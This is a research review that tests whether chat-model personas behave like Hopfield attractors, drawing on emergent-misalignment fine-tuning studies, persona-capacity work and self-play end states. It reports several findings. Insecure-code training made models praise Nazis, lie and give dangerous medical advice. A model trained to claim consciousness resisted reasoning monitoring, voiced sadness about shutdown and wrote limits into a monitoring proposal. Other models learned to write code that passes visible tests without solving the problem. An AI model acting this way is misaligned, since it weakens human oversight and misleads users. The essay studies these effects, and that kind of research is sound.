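Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a vulnerable answer. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data.

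The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned in the study's tests, so the cause seemed to be what the code implied about its author rather than the code itself.

The measured rate depends on both the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and had GPT-4o score the models' answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

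| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code had the larger effect in every model. But secure code also lowered the scores of both Qwen models, so harmful content doesn't explain their whole decline.

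Some models hardly change after harmful fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with stronger effects in larger models. Stopping the training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. Other training data cause more misalignment in small models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and up to 40% of answers from models with 14 billion parameters were misaligned, while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

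### Do different data lead to the same place?

The best evidence for a second basin is that different harmful datasets change a model's activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the average activations of a misaligned model, taking its average during misaligned answers minus its average during aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on other harmful data made them more aligned. Nadaf compared separately trained models and found that they shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with the 0.11 expected by chance.

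Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that assign a persona, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. How much the feature's activation increased after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

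Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found stories about villains and domination.

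Nadaf's experiment suggests that the activation directions behind misaligned answers exist before harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an ordinary chat model the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and derived a small set of directions from the difference in activations. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the derived directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in the fine-tuning data, and all the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

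These experiments show that the directions affect behaviour, but models that move in the same direction don't necessarily end up in the same place. If character varies continuously, different datasets could move models different distances in the same direction. The basin hypothesis predicts that the models would also end up close together.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on the subject of their training and on other subjects. Across five models and many training settings, the two rates followed roughly one straight line, after a transformation that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. This is some evidence against a jump into a second character, which would more naturally leave the rate on other subjects almost unchanged up to some point and then raise it sharply. But these rates are averages, which can hide two distinct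 characters.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad financial advice and stay helpful otherwise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues showing that broad misalignment is much easier to learn than this kind of narrow change, by measures of efficiency and stability. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss by making the bad advice in the training data more probable, and also brings in the persona's other traits.

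Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to see whether it could learn the advice with less broad misalignment. Some schedules repeatedly increased the size of the training steps, which can move the weights from one low point in the loss to another. No run fitted the training data as well as the others while producing meaningfully less broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same low point, or different ones that also cause broad misalignment.

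An easy solution resembles a wide valley only in the loss on the harmful data. Nadaf instead measured the landscape around the original chat model and found that a measure of lost behaviour rose about seven times as steeply along the directions of harmful fine-tuning as along random ones. This shows that the original model is sensitive to changes in those directions, but not that there is another valley further away or that the weights would return by themselves after such a change.

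There is also little sign that the weights cross a ridge between basins. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a sudden turn in the path of the weights during one model's first round of harmful training, but not during later rounds. Such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### A whole character from harmless facts

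Training data can also make a model act as a particular person without naming him. In a 2025 study of "weird generalisation", Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and the data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The model normally behaved as ChatGPT, but when a question included the formatting instruction, it could answer as Hitler and give harmful answers on other subjects. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned.

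This looks like a Hopfield network restoring a stored pattern from a fragment. The biographical facts are the fragment, and the model fills in the rest of the character, including his name and values.

Inference from evidence also explains, without a basin, how a list of individually harmless facts can identify someone quite suddenly. Suppose that before training the odds of this character are one in a billion, and that each fact is three times as likely if he is the speaker. If the facts are independent, the probability that he is the speaker is about 4% after 16 facts, 54% after 19 and 97% after 22.

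The two explanations make different predictions about other experiments:

| Experiment | Pattern completion | Inference from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mix facts about several people | The model settles on one person or a stable blend | Several people remain possible, unless the facts favour one |
| Remove the trigger during a conversation | The character stays | The character fades, unless the model's own replies sustain it |
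| Add facts against the character | Little changes until the model crosses an edge | Each fact lowers the character's probability |

The design of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) could test the first prediction. It puts up to 32 biographical questions and answers about an unnamed person in the context, and compares them with neutral facts and with shuffled facts about other people.

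A trigger doesn't have to match the training instruction exactly. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model another explanation for the strange answers, so that it won't adopt the character in general. It worked in nine of ten training runs when the instruction was absent, but including the instruction again made the model identify as Hitler almost every time. Even telling it never to adopt unexpected characters made it identify as Hitler at substantial rates.

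*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovers suppressed behaviour more strongly when it produces activations closer to those of the training prompt. Recall in a Hopfield network also improves as the starting state gets closer to a stored pattern. But any system that learns to behave differently in one context may do the same in similar contexts, even if it has no attractors. The decisive test is whether the character lasts after the trigger is gone, but Dubiński and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompt whenever they tested for the character.

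### Training a model to claim consciousness

Fine-tuning can change a model broadly even without harmful data. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which the model said it was conscious and had feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, expressed a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, and said that it deserved moral consideration. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It also expressed more empathy towards people and continued to help with tasks it said it disliked. Its expressed attitudes to safety testing by simulated attackers and to having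 a body did not clearly change.

Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same directions, but less. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 already had similar preferences without the fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the traits belong together, as Beckmann and Butlin require of a persona such as Aura, which claims to be conscious.

However, traits can go together because one implies another. A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* argued that people widely connect consciousness with moral worth, and that wanting privacy, autonomy and continued existence follows from this. A model that had learned this connection from human writing could infer those preferences just from its claim to be conscious. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious produced much stronger changes than the fine-tuning did, so role-play is another possible explanation. Preferences that survived further training would be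 better evidence of a stable character, but Chua and colleagues did not test for this.

### One evil character or several?

If harmful fine-tuning leads to a single evil persona, different harmful datasets should produce models with roughly the same traits. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 sensitive questions ten times each, and counted a question as answered harmfully if any of the ten answers was harmful. They also gave each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI, and asked which one it was more like.

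| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as the others, yet identified with the well-behaved AI. The difference also appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. The financial model labelled 99% of its very harmful answers as its own. The insecure-code model did so for only 14% of its very harmful answers, but for 97% of its harmless ones.

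This is strong evidence against a single persona with one set of traits, but it doesn't show that there are exactly two. Weckauff and colleagues reported each model's majority choice over ten attempts, so a model that chose one description six times counts the same as one that chose it ten times. The split was less extreme in Llama 3.1 70B, where the misaligned description won between 76% and 95% of the time in one group and between 1% and 14% in the other. On a separate self-assessment scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the Qwen models that identified with the aligned AI scored 0.28 to 0.41, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning, so their self-image had partly changed too.

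In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right angles. This is more consistent with several dimensions that can vary separately than with a single switch that makes the model evil.

Wang and colleagues also found that models behaved differently depending on the dataset they were trained on. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice produced more satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm feature could produce such errors. No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

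The change can also be limited to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as Python strings. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational control behaved similarly, giving 7.1% misaligned answers when the prompt resembled its training data. These models had learned to show an evil character in some contexts rather than in all conversations. A system with several basins could do this, but so could one that weighs contextual evidence.

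Most of these studies scored single answers rather than long conversations. A model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time could be switching between two stable characters at the start of each reply, or varying within a single broad one. Researchers could test which is happening by continuing the conversations and then deleting the first answer. If there are two stable characters, most conversations that began with a harmful answer should stay harmful after that answer is deleted.

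### How easily further training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues made a GPT-4o model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the original training was unrelated to health. Some kinds of misbehaviour took longer to disappear, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

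*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested this more widely, combining 12 sources of harmful training with 12 kinds of corrective training in three models. Most combinations left little misalignment, whether or not the corrective data were related to the harmful data. If convergence from different harmful datasets is evidence for an evil basin, this result is comparable evidence for an Assistant basin. In both cases, though, the training data were pushing the model towards its new behaviour.

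The quick recovery may also depend on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to restore the model, which then resisted the second round of bad advice. This looked like hysteresis, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

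In another experiment by Weckauff and colleagues, training on data in which the model claimed to be conscious reduced harmful answers when it came after training on the harmful data, but had almost no effect when it came before. This order effect is also weak evidence for hysteresis, because the latest training usually has the most influence. Data in which the model denied being conscious produced a similar reduction, possibly because both datasets cued the model to respond as an AI assistant.

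Recovery can be incomplete even when a model does well on standard tests. After 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Asking for answers as Python strings raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41%. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that training often only partly repaired models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe, and that the result depended on the training method. Repair could also make Llama 3.1 less useful.

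All of this corrective training favoured the Assistant, since secure code and sound advice are both examples of what a careful assistant would write. To test for a basin in the weights, researchers would have to continue training a misaligned model on text that favours neither character and see which way it moved. Rao and colleagues cite an argument by Ji and colleagues that further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned in pre-training. If so, a misaligned model might lose its new character without becoming the Assistant again, because the Assistant is also largely a product of training after pre-training.

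## Is there a limit to the number of personas, and do unplanned ones appear?

Harmful fine-tuning seems to produce several bad characters rather than one, which raises the question of how many a single model can hold. A Hopfield network can reliably store only a limited number of patterns, and once it stores several, it also has stable blends that nobody stored, called spurious states. In chat models, researchers have found personas that blur together and interfere with one another, but they haven't found a number of personas at which recall fails, or a persona that is clearly a spurious state.

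A chat model's capacity could mean the number of personas it can keep distinct, so that their answers differ in the right ways. It could also mean the number it can keep consistent from one answer to the next, or the number it adopts by default, without a description. These numbers may be very different. A model might play thousands of characters tolerably well from descriptions and still have only one default.

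### Why the Hopfield limit doesn't carry over

A Hebbian network can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit, but this limit does not carry over to personas because it applies to unrelated patterns added to the weights one by one. For the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, it would give about 565 personas. Personas overlap heavily, and in Lu and colleagues' maps a small number of directions covered most of the variance between roles. A model can also play a character that a user describes, even if nobody has ever stored it. If a model could produce just three levels of each of eight independent traits, it could play 6,561 characters.

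In one example from *PERSONA*, a character has to turn down an invitation because of urgent work, which calls for low agreeableness and high conscientiousness. The unsteered model's reply was courteous but not firm enough. Adding together the vectors for the two traits produced a suitable refusal. However, Zeng and colleagues found that some pairs of traits weakened each other.

Even a Hopfield network can exceed its usual storage limit when its patterns share features. Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, made each pattern by combining features from a fixed list. When they stored more patterns, recall failed, as it would in an ordinary network. Then the features became stable states, an effect first described in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023).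 With still more patterns, the stored patterns became stable again, and so did combinations of the same features that the network had never stored.

Kalaj and colleagues explain the new states as blends, like the majority blend of A, B and C in the eight-unit network. Blends are normally a fault, but here they let the network recognise new members of the same family. Combining 100 features three at a time, with each used either as it is or reversed, gives about 1.3 million possible blends. The limit is therefore on the number of features, which can grow in proportion to the number of units if each pattern combines only a few features, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of units if each pattern combines them all. Nobody has shown that chat models store personas this way. If they do, there would be too many possible personas for a count to be useful.

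### Telling described characters apart

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models play 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real Americans. They drew a neighbourhood around each real person's answers and counted how many contained at least one simulated person. This coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across the models. Among similar sets of answers, the real ones varied along about 14 dimensions, while seven of the models produced answers that varied along only 5 to 7. The eighth model's answers varied along 22, but it had the lowest coverage, so most of its variety was unlike that of real people.

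Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. It differs from overload in Hopfield's sense because each character had its own prompt and the model's weights never changed, so adding a thousandth character could not degrade the first. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 made little difference to coverage.

The clusters in the answers are also weak evidence for basins. The descriptions gave each person a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, so a model that followed them faithfully would produce clusters anyway. The models exaggerated these levels. In Qwen3-32B, the high and low groups were 13.7 standard deviations apart on average. Researchers of human personality would call a gap of 2 standard deviations huge.

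A model's capacity also depended on what was measured. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned on literary characters, gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items but used the widest range of answers on moral questions. Consistency is separate from capacity. When the models wrote three introductions for each character, differences between characters accounted for between 17% and 51% of the variation in language, and the rest was variation between introductions of the same character.

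### Training several characters into one model

Testing capacity requires putting several characters into the same weights. *Character-LLM* (2023) instead describes a separate model for each character, to avoid a "collision of knowledge between the roles". *Neeko* (2024) reports that when developers add characters one after another, the model gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It therefore gives each character its own block of added weights.

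Hopfield's network with bounded weights also lost its oldest patterns. But this kind of forgetting depends on training order and can happen with only two characters, so it doesn't show that the model has reached its capacity. *SHARP* (2024) compares models trained on a single character with models trained on all the characters together. When training could change all the weights, the single-character models scored slightly higher on fidelity. When it could change only a small set of added weights, the models trained on all the characters did better. If capacity were the problem, training on all the characters should have hurt more with the smaller set of weights, which would fill up first.

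*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, asserts that a model can perfectly emulate only a limited number of characters, but gives no figure. The largest attempt it mentions is Ditto, which trained one model on dialogues for 4,000 characters. The model had written those dialogues itself, so it could already play the characters to some extent.

### Behaviour that leaks between personas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured interference more directly. They trained two small models on four habits, such as mentioning goblins or writing code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each habit separately under each of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models, and then checked whether the habit also appeared under other prompts.

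Habits spread further beyond the training prompt when that prompt put the model in a state closer to its default. Zhao and colleagues measured closeness before any fine-tuning by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Distance from the default correlated with how narrowly a habit stayed confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that a shared default persona influences all the others, so training that changes the default also changes the rest.

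An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They first trained a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then trained it to cheat on coding tasks under the same prompt, it cheated equally often under that prompt and outside it. Without the first stage, the two cheating rates differed by 18.5 percentage points. Training the model to respond like an angel or a competitor under the mentor prompt instead also narrowed the gap, to 7.4 and 11.6 points respectively, so some of the effect may come from any extra training.

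A habit learned under one prompt can leak into answers given without it, much as similar patterns interfere in a Hopfield network, but this leakage doesn't seem to come from a lack of capacity. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and did so in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% without it. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's default answers, the figures became 61% and 4.5%. If the habit and the default answers had been competing for limited capacity, protecting the defaults should have made the habit harder to learn.

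A similar leak happened in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, models from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, partly because training for the optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere, but a third came from other modes. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. This can happen whether or not the personas share a basin.

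### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas already in a model's weights. They used the 16 Myers–Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people by four either-or preferences. For each type, they ran a small set of matching text through the model and scored every weight by multiplying its size by the average activation it receives. They then kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, without training. With 60% of the weights removed, their better method gave Llama 2 13B the intended type in 75% of cases, equivalent to 12 of the 16 types.

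The subnetworks overlap heavily. The sets of weights kept for introverted and extraverted types differed by only 1.34% on average, and those for judging and perceiving types by 0.76%. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that personas mostly share the same mechanisms. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who studied a direction that represents how much a model likes a task. This direction is strongly active for creative writing in the Assistant and for phishing emails in an "evil" persona.

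Some neighbouring types merged. INFJ and INFP, which differ only in judging versus perceiving, had activations with a similarity of 0.988 near the end of the network, and the attempt to produce INFJ gave INFP instead. Two stored patterns in a Hopfield network can also merge when they differ in only a few places. But the switch between ISTJ and ESTJ failed too, and these types differ in introversion, the dimension on which the subnetworks were most distinct.

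Ye and colleagues describe the failed outputs as moving towards the closest attractor, but they never disturbed a persona to see whether it returned. Some of their results look gradual. When they restored the missing weights in one part of an early layer, the model went from 3 thinking and 17 feeling answers to 9 and 11, rather than switching completely. The experiment also can't measure how many personas a model can hold, because each subnetwork is a temporary selection from the same intact model, so adding a seventeenth would not affect the other sixteen.

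### When harmful training blurs the characters

Costa and Vicente found a different kind of failure, which they call persona-model collapse. They suggest that harmful fine-tuning can move the Assistant towards a darker character and may also damage the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct.

They used the four models whose emergent misalignment they had measured, and again compared the original of each with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In character, it rated its agreement with 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times per statement, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

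The insecure versions answered in a more all-or-nothing way. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, including a repeat with a personality questionnaire.

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at either end of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Cases where repeated moral ratings differed by 4 points or more | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

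Characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as one divided by the typical spread of repeated ratings. On average across the four models, it fell by 75% after training on insecure code (roughly four times the original spread) and by 60% after training on secure code (roughly two and a half times). Most of the loss therefore also occurred with harmless training. The effect of insecure code was clearer in the size of the changes. When repeated ratings differed, they usually differed by one point after secure code, but often by two or more after insecure code.

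Bad medical, financial and sports advice had similar but smaller effects on two Qwen models. Consistency fell by 38–47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice.

Two controls make it unlikely that the models had just become less capable. None did clearly worse on a test of general knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o scored 300 out of 300 when looking up numbers in a table and answering in the same format. A switch to a toxic character doesn't explain the results well either. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but the insecure models kept those ratings high and raised most of the others.

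Costa and Vicente then used 1,000 character descriptions to measure how many dimensions the characters occupied in Qwen3 235B. They used the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. For two directions, the ratio is 2 if their variances are equal, and about 1.2 (100 ÷ 82) if their variances are 9 and 1. At the last layer, the insecure version's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, and this fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the insecure version differed from the control by only half a point, and each condition had one training run.

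Qwen3's ordinary answers also became much less coherent after training on insecure code, with their score falling from 99 out of 100 to 51. But the score after training on secure code was lower still, at 46, so incoherence alone doesn't explain the extra narrowing. The researchers left out a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because both kinds of training made it answer most questions with code.

An overloaded Hopfield network also loses the distinctions between its patterns, but the cause is different. Costa and Vicente added no characters and used the same 100 descriptions in the prompts before and after training. The fine-tuning changed weights that the existing characters depended on, which is more like damaging a network than storing too many patterns in it. Even the comparison with damage fits only partly, because damage that blurred characters together should make their average answers more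 alike, but the differences between characters' averages grew by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Three candidates for unplanned personas

No candidate so far is clearly untrained, stable by itself and a blend of trained personas, as a typical spurious state would be.

| Candidate | Untrained? | Stable by itself? | A blend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | No | Plausibly | Plausibly |
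| The mystical voice | Not a training goal | Untested | Uncertain |
| Aura | Not a training goal | Untested | Untested |

Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgamation of many character archetypes. The mixture seems to vary between models, since the traits closest to the Assistant include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. But developers deliberately trained this character, so it isn't a spurious attractor. Askell and colleagues got an assistant from a base model without further training, by putting sample conversations in its context. That assistant is a better candidate, but it may have persisted only because the sample conversations stayed in the context.

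The mystical voice appears when researchers steer Llama or Gemma strongly away from the Assistant. If *a* is the Assistant's average activations and *r* is the average over all the roles, the Assistant Axis is *a* − *r*. Subtracting the axis from *a* once gives *r*, the average role. Subtracting it twice gives 2*r* − *a*, which lies beyond the average. Strong enough steering therefore takes the model past any blend of its roles, to activations that may never normally occur.

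The mystical voice may be a sign of damage. In their jailbreak tests, Lu and colleagues saw text quality decline under strong steering away from the Assistant. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help test this. If those pushes also produced mystical prose, the voice would be a general effect of damage. If only steering away from the Assistant produced it, and it lasted after the steering stopped, it would look more like an attractor. The "spiritual bliss" that some models reach when they talk to each other has a similar tone and occurs without steering.

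The first evidence for Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious, is the emails people sent to Chalmers. People whose chatbot soon went back to normal had little reason to write to him, so we can't tell from the emails how stable Aura is. Beckmann and Butlin's edit to the cache doesn't settle the question either, because they don't report which persona lasted.

Aura may not be new to the model either. Conscious machines are common in fiction, so the model could have learned this character as a whole during pre-training. To find out whether Aura is a blend, researchers could compare the model's activations when it plays Aura with its activations when it plays many known roles. Roughly equal overlaps with several roles, such as the Assistant, a mystic and a fictional robot, would suggest a blend, while one dominant match would suggest an existing character.

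### How to measure capacity and find blends

To measure capacity, researchers could train one model on many invented characters together, each with a made-up name and a random combination of traits. They would then prompt the model with only a name and ask about subjects that were not in the training data, so that it couldn't rely on a description or memorised answers. They would start with ten characters, then try a hundred, a thousand and more, with the same amount of data for each. If the model has a capacity like a Hopfield network's, most of the characters should fail once the total passes a certain number. That number should be higher for larger models and lower for characters that resemble one another. A gradual decline would instead suggest ordinary competition during training.

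The same method could reveal spurious personas. Researchers would train a model on three invented characters, start conversations with different mixtures of the characters' replies, let the model continue, and delete the openings in stages. A spurious persona would be a combination of traits that was in no training example, that emerged from many different openings, and that persisted as the openings were deleted. It should not appear in a copy of the model that never learned the three characters, and it should change when researchers replace one of them.

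## Do conversations between models settle into stable states?

In self-play, two copies of a chat model talk to each other. If they talk for long enough, they often end up in a recognisable kind of conversation, such as mystical celebration or repeated goodbyes. These endings differ between models and recur from many openings, as we would expect of attractors. But researchers have mostly recorded where the conversations end, and have rarely disturbed one that has settled to see whether it returns to the same state.

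Self-play is closer than an ordinary chat to running a network without outside input. In a chat, the user keeps supplying new input, so the model's character may stay steady only because the user's messages do. In self-play, each copy's input is the other copy's output, and only the opening message and any standing instructions come from outside.

The setup still constrains the conversation, though. The opening stays in the context, and each copy receives the other's messages where a user's would normally go. Most experiments also require a reply to every message, so neither copy can end the conversation.

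### "Spiritual bliss"

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes the best-known end state. Two copies of the model talked to each other in 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of such conversations, they quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

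*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that over 90% of the conversations went through all these stages, but Anthropic's figure covers only the talk of consciousness. The later stages varied more. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, while the folded-hands emoji appeared in only 42.5% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about 90% of the total across all 200.

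The model also entered spiritual bliss in automated safety tests that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. This happened within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one test, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with short Buddhist phrases. These tests are better evidence of a pull toward this state than the open-ended conversations, because their starting points were more varied and their tasks directed the model elsewhere.

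However, when Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically finished before any spiritual language appeared. The last stage therefore depended partly on the rule that kept the conversation going.

### What later models do

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, again of 30 turns each, after being told it could act freely.

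| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. Consciousness also became less common as the main topic, falling from 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Both shifts are compatible with attractors, since training changes the weights and could therefore change where a conversation settles.

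None of these models ended every conversation in the same way. A model might have several attractors, or its conversations might pass through the same stages at different speeds. Counting endings at turn 30 can't distinguish between these possibilities. As an example of such stages, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed their experiences, wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye and then traded emoji.

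It is also doubtful that all these end states are personas. Anthropic says it is unclear when such differences amount to personalities rather than trained habits of style. Repeated goodbyes may reveal little about a model's character, because any two polite speakers who had to answer every message would probably produce them. Researchers could test whether a copy in spiritual bliss has a different persona by interrupting it with a question about tax and checking whether its values and manner have changed there too.

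A model may settle into a stable state without a second copy to talk to. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who repeatedly wrote only "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model typically began a story or some other entertainment and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The stories differed, but the conversations followed a fairly consistent course. The user's messages were almost empty, so most of this development must have come from the model responding to its own earlier text.

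It is less clear how Anthropic's newest models behave in self-play, because the tables of contents in the system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) include no section on it.

### Informal comparisons

Informal tests posted online in early 2026 suggest that models from other companies have their own end states. In one set of tests, two copies of each model talked for 30 turns after five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss anything. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and write procedures, while Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing excited strings of invented words.

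In the most useful of these tests, the system prompt told GPT-5.2 to avoid systems, mathematics and code, to keep it from reaching its usual ending. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject but analysed it like engineers tracing a fault. An attractor would produce this return to an engineering style despite the instruction, but the cause could also be that the instruction lost influence as the conversation grew longer.

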